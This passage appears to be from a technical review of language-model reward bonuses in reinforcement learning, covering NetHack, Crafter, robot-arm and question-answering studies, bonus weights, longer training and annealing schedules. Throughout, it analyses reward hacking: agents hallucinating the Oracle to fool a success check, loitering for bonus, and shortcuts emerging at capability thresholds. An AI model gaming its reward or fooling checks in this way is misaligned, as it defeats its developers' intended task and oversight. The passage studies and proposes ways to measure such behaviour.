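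Even the perfect instruction bonus had a drawback. The expert's instructions led the agent to a rope by way of a ladder and a conveyor belt, but agents that explored with only the novelty bonus discovered that they could jump straight to it. Departing from the expected route is not always a fault, since this jump, unlike the hallucinated Oracle, achieves the purpose of the task.

### A remedy and its limits

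BiMI changes the bonus in two ways. It pays once, and only when the similarity exceeds a threshold $\hat q$, which Huang and colleagues set high enough to exclude many errors while still accepting about 90 per cent of correct examples. It also reduces the payment for instructions that the reward model seems to recognise all the time:

$$r_{\text{BiMI}}=\max\big(\mathbb{1}[\text{similarity}\ge\hat q]-p(l),\,0\big)$$

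Here $p(l)$ is the share of recent steps on which the model marked instruction $l$ as fulfilled. If it marked "climb the ladder" as fulfilled on 60 per cent of steps, whatever the agent was doing, the bonus for that instruction would fall from 1 to 0.4.

The remedy worked best in Minigrid, where it raised the score from 19.4 to 33.6. In Montezuma's Revenge, it greatly reduced the rewards for falling off cliffs, and combined with the novelty bonus it scored 60 per cent higher than the novelty bonus alone. In Minigrid, the same combination was hardly better than the novelty bonus alone (56.2 against 55.5), so most of the remedy's gain there came from undoing harm.

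In Crafter, BiMI made the image bonus worse. The agent must eat and drink repeatedly to stay alive, and BiMI's reduction for frequent instructions penalised those actions. The fixed list of instructions also had no instruction for responding to a zombie attack. Every agent with an image bonus scored lower than PPO without one.

### What a larger bonus weight should do

Raising the bonus weight should make shortcuts that exploit the bonus more attractive. Suppose an honest policy has a task return of 1 and a bonus return of 2, while loitering beside a rewarding object has a task return of 0 and a bonus return of 6. By the formula for the switch point, loitering has the higher combined return when $w/v$ exceeds 0.25, and its advantage grows as $w$ increases further.

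Huang and colleagues give a more general argument, based on a result by Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan from 2021. They treat the bonus as an estimate $h(s)$ of how much reward the agent can still earn from state $s$. The true amount, for the best possible policy, is $V^*(s)$. The agent receives the estimate with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and its discount factor shrinks from $\gamma$ to $(1-w)\gamma$, so that it relies more on the estimate and less on rewards far in the future. The loss caused by changing the reward in this way is at most

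$$w\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big((1-w)\gamma\big)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\right]\right)$$

The first sum follows the best policy $\pi^*$ and measures how much the bonus undervalues good states. The second follows the agent's own policy $\pi$ and measures how much the bonus overvalues the states that the agent visits. ($\tilde V^*$ is the highest value obtainable with the changed reward.) If the estimate is never too high, the second sum is zero or negative. If it is too high for some states, the agent may visit them more often, which makes the second sum larger. This feedback is why Huang and colleagues expect false positives to do more harm than false negatives.

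At $w=0$, the upper limit on the loss is zero because the agent is solving the original problem. The limit rises with $w$, but the loss itself need not rise with every increase. Huang and colleagues varied how many false rewards the agent could collect but did not test a range of bonus weights.

A similar result exists for language models, which developers often train to maximise a learned reward while a penalty keeps them close to their original behaviour. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the outcome departs further from the ideal as the errors in the reward grow and the penalty shrinks. Doubling the weight of the reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty. Motif's agents have no such penalty, so the comparison supports the direction of the effect but does not indicate its size.

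The bonus weight has no such predictable effect on hallucinating the Oracle. With $w$ at zero, the agent never acquires the skills it needs for this trick, so a moderate increase can make the trick more common. Once the agent can both hallucinate the Oracle and reach the real one, a larger $w$ might favour reaching the real one, because travelling through several levels produces more new messages than waiting on the first. At a very high $w$, the agent might avoid success, since success ends the episode and any further bonuses. The rate of hallucination could therefore rise and then fall as $w$ increases, and the prompt could shift this pattern.

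### What a sweep would have to record

No published experiment has measured how often agents hallucinate the Oracle at different reward weights. Motif's sweep covered only the score task. Zheng and colleagues included sparse tasks in their sweep, but they measured whether agents succeeded, not how they did it.

Such an experiment would need more than the ordinary success rate, which falls when an agent exploits the bonus at the expense of the task but rises when an agent learns to fool the success check. For each success, the experimenter would have to record whether the agent was hallucinating and which dungeon level it was on. Survival time and the number of monsters killed would help show whether an agent rarely cheated because it behaved well or because it lacked skill. Training agents with oracle-sober at the same weights would show how often agents could have reached the real Oracle.

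The experiment should vary $w$ and $v$ separately and include more than one prompt. It would also need many runs, because one run may discover the trick and use it in most later episodes, while another never discovers it. If three runs out of ten learned to hallucinate the Oracle, the true proportion could be from 7 to 65 per cent. An experimenter would need about 40 runs at each weight to distinguish reliably between a weight at which 30 per cent of runs learn the trick and one at which 60 per cent do.

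## What longer training changes

An agent trained for longer usually gets better at earning both rewards. It also reaches parts of the game that the language model never judged and has more chances to find a shortcut. A rising score can hide either of these problems, so a study's results depend a good deal on when it measures its agents.

### Early leads and final results

The ranking of two methods can depend on when training stops. In NetHack's easiest staircase task, Klissarov and colleagues found that Motif's agents learned faster than agents trained with random network distillation, a novelty bonus, but succeeded less often by the end of training.

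Random network distillation gives a bonus for novelty, which it measures by a neural network's prediction errors. The network keeps learning, so its errors shrink and the bonus for familiar places fades throughout training. Motif's counts, by contrast, restart with each episode, so an agent that has opened a thousand doors still earns the full bonus for the first door of its next game, when it may no longer need the guidance.

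It is less clear that the bonus keeps skilled agents away from the stairs. With Motif's default weights, a discount factor of 0.99 and a new message worth 0.1, a ten-step detour to collect the message increases the agent's discounted return only if the stairs are more than about 600 steps away, because the detour also delays the reward of 500 for success. Unless the training code clips the success reward, a skilled agent should lose little time this way. The agent may instead have learned habits from the bonus early in training, such as seeking fights, that sometimes kill it before it finds the stairs. A record of how the failed episodes ended would help decide between these explanations.

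On harder tasks, longer training does not make up for the lack of a bonus. Zheng and colleagues trained all their agents for two billion steps. Those with only the task reward still failed completely on every sparse task, while ONI's agents made substantial progress.

A comparison between ONI and Motif also has to account for the billion steps of play used to collect Motif's messages before the agent starts training. Including those steps, a Motif agent trained for one billion steps has used about as much play as an ONI agent trained for two billion. However, Klissarov and colleagues could reuse the same messages for every agent they trained, so they only had to collect them once.

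ONI also starts slowly. To avoid overfitting its reward model to a few answers, it updates the model only briefly as each batch arrives, and switches to continuous updates after 25,000 answers. If the answers arrive at a steady rate, the switch comes after about 60 million steps.

### Crafter after one, five and ten million steps

Crafter's standard protocol stops at one million steps. Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, also give scores at five million for three methods in which a language model guides the agent. SGA-ACR is their own method, and AdaRefiner and Causal-aware LLMs are earlier ones:

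| Method | What the language model supplies | Score at 1 million steps | Score at 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA-ACR | Plans and a bonus for completing them | 17.6 ± 1.2 | 29.6 ± 1.1 |
| AdaRefiner | Subgoals | 14.3 ± 1.6 | 26.8 ± 1.7 |
| Causal-aware LLMs | Subgoals | 13.2 ± 1.5 | 27.7 ± 1.4 |
| PPO with a ResNet (a deeper image network) | Nothing | 14.9 ± 1.4 | Not given |
| PPO | Nothing | 11.3 ± 1.2 | Not given |

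The two older methods roughly doubled their scores between one and five million steps, but their average reward rose by only about a quarter (from 10.1 to 12.5 for AdaRefiner). The extra training therefore helped mainly with rarer achievements, which count for more in the score than in the reward.

Part of the rise occurs because the score counts every training episode, including the early ones. Suppose an agent never collects iron in its first 800,000 steps, then collects it in half of its episodes without improving any further. If its episodes stay the same length, its success rate is 10 per cent at one million steps and 42 per cent at five million, because the early failures make up a smaller part of the total.

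SGA-ACR's lead over the better of the two older methods shrank from 23 per cent at one million steps to 7 per cent at five million. (These figures are calculated from the table; the paper's text gives 16.5 and 5.8 per cent.) The two older methods also swapped ranks, but the differences between them are smaller than the spread of their results.

The scores may understate what the older methods can do. Fan and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, to run the methods they compared, and found that AdaRefiner and Causal-aware LLMs both improved with larger models. For methods without public code, they took results from the original papers, and their table does not mark which results those are.

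Only SGA-ACR clearly uses a language-model bonus. Every 100 steps, or sooner if the agent finishes early, its language models propose a plan of three subgoals, such as collecting wood, placing a table and making a sword. A program checks for changes in what the agent sees and carries, and adds 0.2 to the reward the first time the agent completes each subgoal in the plan, compared with 1 for unlocking an achievement. Fan and colleagues describe the two older methods as planners that give the agent subgoals, so the growth in those methods' scores is weak evidence about the effect of a bonus.

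Removing SGA-ACR's bonus lowered its score from 17.6 to 16.1. Giving the bonus every time the agent repeated a subgoal lowered the score to 15.5, so a badly designed bonus was no better than no bonus. These differences are not much larger than the spread of the results. Fan and colleagues made both comparisons at one million steps, so it is unknown whether the bonus still helps at five million.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for longer on Craftax-Classic, a much faster version of Crafter. Their method, SGRL, uses goals and restrictions on the agent's actions instead of a bonus. A language model writes a program that chooses goals and gives each a priority. The model also decides which actions suit each goal, and a mask blocks the others. Of the methods Qi and colleagues compared, only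 ELLM was designed around a language-model bonus:

| Method | Score at 5 million steps | Score at 10 million steps | Time for 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRL | 33.8 ± 1.5 | 43.9 ± 2.6 | 45 minutes |
| AdaRefiner | 28.5 ± 2.3 | Not given | 46 hours |
| ELLM | 28.4 ± 2.5 | Not given | 15 hours |
| PPO | 24.8 ± 5.7 | Not given | 6 minutes |

The times follow from the training speeds that Qi and colleagues report. Comparing methods at an equal number of steps favors those that query a language model often. In the 45 minutes that SGRL needs for five million steps, PPO could complete about 37 million.

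SGRL's agents first collected a diamond shortly after 3.7 million steps, while none of the other methods had done so by five million. At ten million steps, SGRL's average reward was 14.9, slightly above human experts' 14.3, but its score was still below their 50.5. The agents were very reliable at common achievements but still worse than people at some rare ones.

The learning curves also show that strict guidance can help early and hurt later. Qi and colleagues tested a version of SGRL that never relaxes the mask. It did well at first, but SGRL, which loosens the mask on a schedule, overtook it. At ten million steps the strict version scored 38.5, compared with 43.9 for SGRL and 40.0 for a version with no mask. Qi and colleagues suggest that relying too much on the language model can leave an agent with a mediocre policy. A mask limits an agent more directly than a bonus does, so a constant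 bonus may not have the same effect.

### Slow learning and weak baselines

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, argue that language rewards can slow learning, and that earlier studies found gains because they compared their agents with weak ones. They attribute this slowdown to rewarding an agent for partly following an instruction. For example, an agent told to "cut down the tree" may get some reward for matching only the action or only the object.

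A simple case shows why this could slow learning. Say that an agent succeeds with probability $P$ and otherwise follows the instruction only in part. If the average return is $G_s$ for a success and $G_p$ for a partial match, the expected return is

$$P\,G_s+(1-P)\,G_p = G_p+P\,(G_s-G_p)$$

The agent's gain from succeeding more often depends on the gap $G_s-G_p$ between the value of success and the value of a partial match. If success is worth 10 and a partial match is worth 0, the gap is 10. If a partial match is worth 8 instead, the gap is 2, and the incentive to complete the task is a fifth as strong.

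Huang and colleagues derive a similar result for actor-critic algorithms, which include PPO. Their formula also contains a term that pulls the agent towards whatever earned the partial reward. As long as success earns more than the partial reward, the agent should still learn to succeed eventually, so the theory predicts slower learning but not a worse final policy.

The derivation assumes a game that has no chance events and always starts from the same state, which does not describe NetHack. The derivation also matters little before the first success, when an agent without the bonus has nothing to learn from.

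Huang and colleagues tested the idea in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, with instructions taken from game forums. One version of the bonus came from a classifier that they had trained on 5,000 annotated clips of play. Another compared the agent's actions with a list of correct ones, so that they could control the errors exactly. It followed one of three rules:

- The agent earns 1 for following an instruction completely and in the right order.
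- The agent can also earn 0.5 for a partial match, but the order still matters.
- The order no longer matters.

PPO alone struggled in all three rooms. With the language reward it found solutions, but its success rates were modest, and agents that used the trained classifier still had difficulty in the room with the most intricate sequence of actions. Agents with language rewards also learned more slowly than agents that already explored well. Similarly, in the experiments in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, a novelty bonus did better alone than with a faulty instruction bonus.

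Some of the Crafter results support the complaint about baselines. At one million steps, PPO with the deeper network scored at least as well as AdaRefiner and Causal-aware LLMs, which both look like clear improvements over ordinary PPO. On Craftax-Classic, AdaRefiner and ELLM beat PPO by less than four points at five million steps. That difference could be chance, because each method had five runs and PPO's results varied so much.

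The complaint applies less to NetHack. Klissarov and colleagues tuned three novelty bonuses, and none came close to Motif on the score task. The results were closer on the task of reaching the fourth dungeon level, where they report in their appendix that some of the rival methods made gains when they also received the task reward. On the easiest staircase task, a novelty bonus eventually did best. A language model's judgement seems to help most where an agent is unlikely to find the task reward by looking for novelty.

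### Play that the language model has not judged

Motif's agents sometimes score twice as high as the agents whose messages trained the reward model, so they must meet situations that are rare or absent in its training data. Klissarov and colleagues held back a fifth of the labelled pairs to check the reward model, but those pairs came from the same play as the rest, so accuracy on them does not measure how accurate the model is on better play.

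Klissarov and colleagues ran a more informative test in which they removed high-scoring episodes from the data. With a limit of 700 points, about 100,000 of the 500,000 pairs remained, and Motif's performance hardly changed. With a limit of 400, only a few tens of thousands remained, and performance collapsed.

The collapse may depend more on the amount of data than on its quality. In another test, Klissarov and colleagues removed both the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring episodes, which reduced the variety of the data without lowering its overall quality. Performance again held up at around 100,000 pairs and collapsed at a few tens of thousands. A reward model can therefore handle play somewhat better than the play it was trained on, perhaps because NetHack's messages follow patterns. A network that has learned to give "You kill the newt!" a high reward will probably do the same when the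 sentence names a more dangerous monster.

Motif's reward model is fixed, which gives the agent a stable target but also means the model's mistakes go uncorrected. A longer run gives the agent more opportunity to learn which worthless messages earn a bonus.

ONI labels new messages as the agent encounters them, but its lookup and classification variants query the language model about each message only once. If the language model misjudges a message in the first hour, the label stays wrong until training ends. The labels also ignore the agent's progress, so killing a newt counts as helpful even after the agent no longer needs the experience. Updating the reward model extends its coverage to new messages but doesn't correct the language model's earlier labels.

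Late in training, the classifier's outputs are close to 0 or 1. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to each message having a single label. An output can be close to 0 or 1 even when the label is wrong.

Coverage was not the main constraint on ONI's tasks. Using four GPUs for the language model instead of one produced many more labels but no significant improvement. When Zheng and colleagues kept only one label in a hundred, the classification variant performed about as well as before, while the lookup variant, which cannot generalise, did much worse.

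These tasks take place in the earliest part of NetHack, where agents see only a small fraction of the game's possible messages. Even after two billion steps, the agents may have seen little that differed from what the language model had already judged. A stronger test of drift would need agents that survive much deeper in the dungeon.

In ONI's ranking variant, the running average also shifts, so each good event should earn a smaller bonus as such events become more common. The effect is probably small, because most screens in the average have a blank message. If 15 per cent of screens have a message and the value of a typical message rises by one point, the average rises by only 0.15 points.

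The choice of messages to compare can matter more than the updating itself. Zheng and colleagues tried giving each distinct message the same chance of selection, however often it appeared in play. There were about 70,000 distinct messages, so the blank one, which the agent sees most of the time, would appear in only about one pair in 35,000. The ranking variant failed to learn under this scheme but worked when common messages appeared in more of the comparisons.

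ONI's classification variant matched Motif outside the oracle task, so agents can evidently learn from a reward that changes during training. This does not show that updating the reward model is better than keeping it fixed, because the two systems also use different labels and data.

Guidance can also adapt to what the agent is able to do. SGA-ACR's planners receive data on how often the agent has completed each subgoal, so that they can favour realistic ones. Removing this data lowered the score at one million steps from 17.6 to 16.8, which is within the spread of the results. In SGRL, the language model revises the priorities of the goals every two million steps. Removing the priorities altogether lowered the score at ten million steps from 43.9 to 35.3, but this comparison does not isolate the benefit of revising them.

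### More time to find a shortcut

An agent that trains for long enough will probably find even a rare shortcut. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a shortcut in any one episode, and each episode lasts 5,000 steps. After 100 million steps, or 20,000 episodes, the probability that it has found the shortcut is about 18 per cent. After two billion steps, the length of ONI's runs, the probability is about 98 per cent.

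The chance per episode also changes as the agent improves. Suppose hallucinating the Oracle depends on four independent events, from killing the yellow mold to leaving the next monster alone, and each has a probability of 0.1. The whole sequence happens once in 10,000 episodes. If training doubles each probability to 0.2, the sequence happens once in 625 episodes, and if each reaches 0.4, it happens about once in 39. Steady improvement at ordinary skills can therefore produce a *capability threshold*, a level of skill at which a shortcut suddenly becomes reachable.

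The behaviour can also change even more abruptly. Before the first success, training does not encourage the agent to repeat the sequence. Once the agent succeeds, PPO reinforces the sequence, and the next success comes sooner. An agent evaluated shortly before its first success would look honest.

Longer training does not necessarily undo the habit. A stronger agent might be able to reach the real Oracle, but it would get the same reward for doing so, and an agent that stays on the first level gets no practice at making the journey. It would probably switch only if it happened to explore further and found that reaching the real Oracle was quicker.

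Neither the Motif paper nor the ONI paper reports measurements of human-like behaviour or the shortcut rate at successive points in training. Klissarov and colleagues give a single pet-killing rate for each kind of agent. The score-only agents' rate of 99.4 per cent must have developed during training, since an agent acting at random could hardly kill its pet so consistently. The bonus-only agents' rate of 33.4 per cent is harder to interpret. It could have fallen to that level as the agents learned to fight monsters instead, or still have been rising as they became strong enough to kill a dog. The comparison of people and agents in Crafter measured exploration episode by episode, but none of those agents had a language-model bonus.

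The measurements would require few resources. Researchers could save 100 episodes every 100 million steps from agents trained with the bonus, using the same routine that supplied Motif's messages. These episodes would show when pet killing rises or falls and when hallucination begins. If an agent used a shortcut in 5 per cent of its episodes, a sample of 100 would have a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one example. The chance falls to 63 per cent for a shortcut used in 1 per cent of episodes, so catching a shortcut soon after it first appears would take several hundred episodes per checkpoint.

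## What annealing the bonus changes

With annealing, the agent receives a language-model bonus while it learns the basics and loses it later. Klissarov and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues kept their reward weights constant in NetHack, so the evidence on annealing comes from robot arms, Crafter and language models that answer questions.

### Four schedules

Let $t$ be the number of training steps so far, $T$ the length of the run and $w_0$ the starting weight. A linear fade lowers the weight by the same amount at every step:

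$$w(t)=w_0\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

A cosine fade stays near full strength for longer, falls fastest in the middle and levels off towards the end:

$$w(t)=\frac{w_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

Both follow the clock, whether or not the agent has learned anything. A fade tied to success follows a measure of progress $P$ between 0 and 1 instead:

$$w=w_{\min}+(w_{\max}-w_{\min})(1-P)$$

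If the agent gets worse again, $P$ falls and the bonus returns. The last option is a hard switch at some step $t_s$, which changes both weights at once:

$$(w,v)=\begin{cases}(w_0,\,0) & t<t_s\\ (0,\,v_0) & t\ge t_s\end{cases}$$

Fading the bonus on a fixed schedule is risky in sparse tasks. If an agent with a constant bonus would first find the Oracle after 1.2 billion steps, a linear fade over one billion steps removes the bonus before then, and the agent stops earning any reward. If the fade depended on success instead, the bonus would still be at full strength.

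Some training code standardises advantages, which cancels the effect of the weight when the bonus is the only reward. Before the agent's first success, the bonus may then keep nearly its full influence until the weight reaches zero, when the agent suddenly has nothing to learn from.

### When the preference flips

In the earlier example, policy A had a task return of 10 and a bonus return of 2, and policy B had 8 and 6. B is better when the ratio $w/v$ is above 0.5. If the ratio falls linearly from 1 to 0, A becomes the better policy exactly halfway through training. For other pairs of policies, the timing depends on the shape of the fade:

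| Ratio at which the preference flips | Linear fade | Cosine fade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% of training | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |

If a preference flips only at a low ratio, the agent has little time left to change its behavior. When the flip comes at a ratio of 0.1, fading the bonus linearly leaves a tenth of the run, and fading it along a cosine leaves a fifth.

In theory, a vanishing bonus restores the task's best policy, because at $w=0$ only the task return counts. The ratio need not even reach zero. Suppose that every policy except the best one falls short of the highest task return by at least $\Delta$, and that bonus returns lie between 0 and $B_{\max}$. A worse policy can then gain at most $wB_{\max}$ from the bonus and loses at least $v\Delta$ on the task, so the task's best policy wins whenever

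$$\frac{w}{v}<\frac{\Delta}{B_{\max}}$$

For policies A and B, this limit is $2/6$, or about 0.33. The true switch point is higher because A also earns some bonus. (Potential-based shaping needs no fade, since it leaves the best policy unchanged at any weight.)

When two policies tie for the highest task return, any positive bonus weight makes the one that earns more bonus optimal. Once the weight is annealed to zero, both are optimal, so switching from the one it has learned would not increase the agent's reward.

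In practice, PPO learns only from the actions the agent takes. Suppose that A and B differ in a single choice early in the game, and that halfway through training the agent makes B's choice 99.9 per cent of the time. It then tries A once in 1,000 episodes on average, so a batch of 200 episodes has an 82 per cent chance of containing no example of A. If the agent does try A just after the flip, A looks barely better than B. A is better by 2 points by the end of the fade, but an agent that has kept practising B may have almost stopped trying A by then. If A requires several unusual choices in a row, the agent may never complete it.

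The agent therefore has to keep exploring while the bonus fades. Many PPO programs include a term that rewards some randomness in the agent's choices. If an experimenter lowers this term on the same schedule as the bonus, the agent has more trouble abandoning the behavior it learned from the bonus just as the bonus for it disappears.

### Fading a robot's bonus as it succeeds

Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, tie the fade to success. Their method extends FuRL, the robot-arm method of Fu and colleagues. After each attempt, a small vision-language model looks at several frames and fills in a form about what went wrong, for example that the gripper came at a button from the side and slid off. The bonus $\tilde r$ depends on how much closer the robot has moved to its goal since the last step, and on how much better the camera image now matches the written diagnosis. It lies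 between −1 and 1. The robot learns from

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+m\,\rho\,\tilde r$$

Here $m$ is 1 on steps where the task reward is negative, meaning that the robot has not succeeded, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\rho$ follows the success-tied formula above, between limits $\rho_{\min}$ and $\rho_{\max}$, with

$$P=\max\left(\bar s,\;q^2\right)$$

$\bar s$ is a running average of the success rate. $q$ is the share of recent steps on which the robot moved closer to the goal, as measured by the bonus's own comparison of images and text.

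If the weight is limited to between 0.1 and 0.5, a robot that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has $P=0.8$ and a weight of 0.18. A robot that has never succeeded, but approaches the goal on half of its steps, has $P=0.25$ and a weight of 0.4. If 90 per cent of its steps look like progress, its weight drops to about 0.18 without a single success. That drop could withdraw help too early when the camera is misleading, but it also limits what a robot can earn from apparent progress that never leads to success.

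Chowdhury and colleagues set $\rho_{\min}$ above zero, so the weight never reaches zero. They describe the bonus as potential-based, which would make it harmless even if it never went away, but they also apply tanh to each change, so gains and losses no longer cancel. Without discounting, ten small advances of 0.5 on their scale add 4.6 in total, while a single retreat of 5 subtracts only 1. A robot could in principle gain bonus overall by moving forward in small steps and back in one large one.

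To test the schedule, they replaced the changing weight with a fixed one and kept everything else. The table compares the success rates, averaged over three runs per task:

| Task | Changing weight | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 93.3% | 13.3% |
| Pushing a puck | 100% | 66.7% |
| Four tasks with doors and drawers | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 98.9% | 80.0% |

The whole difference comes from two tasks. In the puck task, judging by the reported spread, two runs with the fixed weight succeeded every time and the third never did. In the button task, success also fell to between 10 and 33 per cent when the researchers removed any other part of the method, so the task seems sensitive to almost any change. They do not give the value of the fixed weight, and a different constant might have worked as well as fading. The test mildly favours fading, but it measured only success rates,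 so it does not show how the robots behaved as the bonus shrank.

### Fading a mask in Crafter

SGRL, the Crafter method of Qi and colleagues, fades the mask that blocks actions unsuited to the current goal. At each step, the agent may use a blocked action anyway with probability $\xi$. A value of 1 means that the mask has no effect, and 0 means that it is absolute. The default schedule has three stages:

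$$\xi(t)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{0.4T}\right) & t<0.4T\\[4pt] \tfrac12\left(1-\cos\frac{\pi (t-0.4T)}{0.4T}\right) & 0.4T\le t<0.8T\\[4pt] 1 & t\ge 0.8T\end{cases}$$

Guidance is therefore absent at the start, strictest at 40 per cent of training, and gone by 80 per cent. This is an unusual order, since most schedules guide a beginner most strongly. Qi and colleagues compared it with three others on Craftax-Classic:

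| Schedule | How the mask changes | What the agents achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, $\xi=t/T$ | Strict at first, then steadily looser | Reached fairly advanced achievements soonest, then levelled off |
| Exponential, $\xi=1-e^{-t/\tau}$ | Strict at first, then rapidly looser | Never collected a diamond in ten million steps |
| Three-stage linear | Loose, strict at 40%, gone by 80%, in straight lines | Kept up with the cosine version early, then fell behind on the hardest achievements |
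| Three-stage cosine | The same stages, with smooth curves | Did best on iron pickaxes and diamonds |

The schedules differ in how much guidance they give as well as when they give it. Averaged over the run, the linear schedule applies the mask at half strength and both three-stage schedules apply it at 40 per cent. The exponential schedule's average depends on the constant $\tau$ and may be far lower, at 10 per cent if $\tau$ is a tenth of the run. The exponential schedule's failure to reach diamonds could therefore come from too little guidance overall.

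The two three-stage schedules make a fairer comparison because they have the same average and turning points. The cosine version spends more time near both extremes. Qi and colleagues suggest that its smoother changes make learning more stable, but they did not test this separately.

A mask that never loosens shows more clearly what removing guidance achieves:

| Version | Score at 5 million steps | Score at 10 million steps | Gain |
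|---|---|---|---|
| Mask on the three-stage cosine schedule | 33.8 ± 1.5 | 43.9 ± 2.6 | 10.1 |
| Permanent mask | 34.2 ± 1.7 | 38.5 ± 1.9 | 4.3 |
| No mask | 30.9 ± 1.3 | 40.0 ± 2.1 | 9.1 |

At five million steps, agents trained with the permanent mask did as well as those trained with the scheduled one, but afterwards they improved less than half as much. Qi and colleagues report that the agents with the scheduled mask pulled clearly ahead on most of the harder achievements after about eight million steps, which is when the schedule removes the mask in a ten-million-step run.

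An annealed bonus might not produce the same pattern. SGRL's agents learn from the task reward throughout, so the mask limits which actions they can take but doesn't change the reward for those actions. Once the mask is removed, they can immediately try better actions that it had blocked. An agent whose bonus fades could have tried those actions all along but had learned to prefer others. SGRL also keeps giving its agents the language model's goals as part of their input after the mask is removed, so they always have some guidance from the model.

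### Fading a judge's score for a language model

The agent can itself be a language model. He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, reasoning about the results and, if necessary, correcting its first answer. Its task reward measures how closely the final answer matches the right one. Three bonuses come on top:

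- The thinking reward rates the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 1.
- The sufficiency reward is 1 if the reasoning and the retrieved documents contain enough information for the right answer, and 0 otherwise.
- The reflection reward is 1 for correcting a wrong answer and −1 for spoiling a right one.

A second language model, Qwen3-8B, judges the first two, so these are language-model bonuses in the same sense as Motif's. The third comes from comparing the answers with the correct one. The weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, so the bonuses can add up to 1.2, more than the maximum of 1 for the answer. He and colleagues worried that the model would pursue the bonuses at the expense of accuracy, and multiplied all three by a factor that falls late in training:

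$$a_t=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\frac{t-0.9T}{10}\right)}$$

In a run of 500 updates, this factor is still 0.99 after 400 updates, passes 0.5 at 450 and ends below 0.01. Because the width of the drop is fixed, a run of only 100 updates would end with 27 per cent of the bonus still in place. (The pseudocode in the appendix has a different formula, under which the factor would rise, but the description in the text clearly calls for a late fall.)

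The late fade ranked first or second on all four sets of questions when compared with a linear fade, a constant weight and another curve that falls early. The linear fade did worst, with 2.35 percentage points fewer exact answers on average. The constant weight gave stable results but not the best ones.

He and colleagues conclude that the linear fade withdraws the bonuses too soon. But it also gives less bonus in total, averaging about half of the full amount, compared with about nine tenths for the late fade in a long run. Testing a linear fade with twice the starting weight would help separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. The difference is also small given the number of test questions. Three sets have 500 questions and the fourth has 125, so the standard error of an average difference could be as large as 2 points, although testing both models on the same questions probably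 makes it smaller.

The full method answered 39.3 per cent of questions exactly, averaged over the four sets, compared with 33.8 per cent for training on the answer reward with the same basic algorithm. The linear fade would therefore keep more than half of the 5.5-point improvement. The choice of schedule mattered less than including the bonuses and the other parts of the method.

He and colleagues' training algorithm can also weaken the effect of annealing. For each question, the model writes five answers, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If all five answers earn the same task reward, the judge's scores supply most or all of the remaining differences. The division restores those differences to full size, whether $a_t$ is 1 or 0.01, so the model would keep learning from the judge on such questions until the end of training. To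 keep training stable, they discard questions on which the answers are all right or all wrong. This also removes most of the cases in which annealing would have no effect.

### Switching from the bonus to the task

ELLM makes the most complete switch, because a new agent learns the task and the bonus-trained agent only suggests some of the new agent's exploratory actions. Du and colleagues found that this usually matched or outperformed other exploration methods. The new agent can use the first agent's discoveries without adopting its preferences, and it learns to avoid suggested actions that turn out to be useless.

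*Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (Adeniji, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents LAMP, a method that carries the trained agent itself from one phase of training to the next. LAMP first trains a policy on a reward for matching written instructions. A frozen model, which learned to relate pictures to language from the first-person videos in Ego4D, computes this reward from camera images. In the second phase, the same policy continues to learn, now from the reward for a particular task.

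The second phase rewards only the task, so mistakes in the image-based reward can no longer raise a bad policy's reward, but they can still leave the robot with a poor starting policy. A robot that has learned to hover near a door handle will still do so when the second phase begins, and a sparse task reward provides no signal to change this until the robot opens the door by chance. The new agent in ELLM avoids this problem but must learn the useful skills from scratch.

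A hard switch also leaves PPO with an outdated estimate of future reward. Suppose the estimate for policy B is 14, with 8 from the task and 6 from the bonus, and the bonus is suddenly removed. Every result then falls short of the estimate, so for a while both good and bad actions seem worse than expected. Standardising the advantages softens this effect because it compares actions within a batch. Fading the bonus gradually gives the estimate time to adjust.

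### What survives the fade

None of these experiments kept training agents for long after removing a bonus and then measured their habits. SGRL's agents did play without a mask for the last fifth of training, but Qi and colleagues recorded achievements and reward rather than habits. Which habits survive therefore has to be inferred mainly from the remaining incentives.

Skills that the task needs should last after the bonus fades, because the task reward still reinforces them. An agent that has learned to fight for Motif's bonus, for example, still needs to fight to raise its score. Skills that do not affect the task reward are more likely to be lost. When He and colleagues trained their model without the thinking reward, it earned a similar answer reward, but the judge's rating of its reasoning fluctuated and declined. A model that lost the thinking reward halfway through training might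 decline in the same way, whereas fading the reward in the last tenth of the run leaves little time for this to happen.

A style of reasoning can outlast the bonus, at least briefly. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Outside the Policy*, trained models on mathematics problems and sometimes put a worked example in front of the problem. In one version of their method, a correct answer produced with such an example earned a bonus that fell linearly from 1 to 0. No language model judged these answers, so this is only a parallel case. At the end of training, the models that had received the bonus still wrote more in the style of the examples than models trained without it. However, the bonus reached zero only as training ended, so the models had no time to lose the style.

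The extra reward, which faded over training, made little difference to accuracy. On problems like those used in training, the smaller model averaged 51.4 per cent with it and 52.5 without, while the larger model averaged 65.0 with it and 65.7 without. On unrelated questions, the smaller model scored 2.6 points higher with it and the larger model 1.0 point higher. The researchers did not test a constant extra reward, so these figures do not isolate the effect of fading it.

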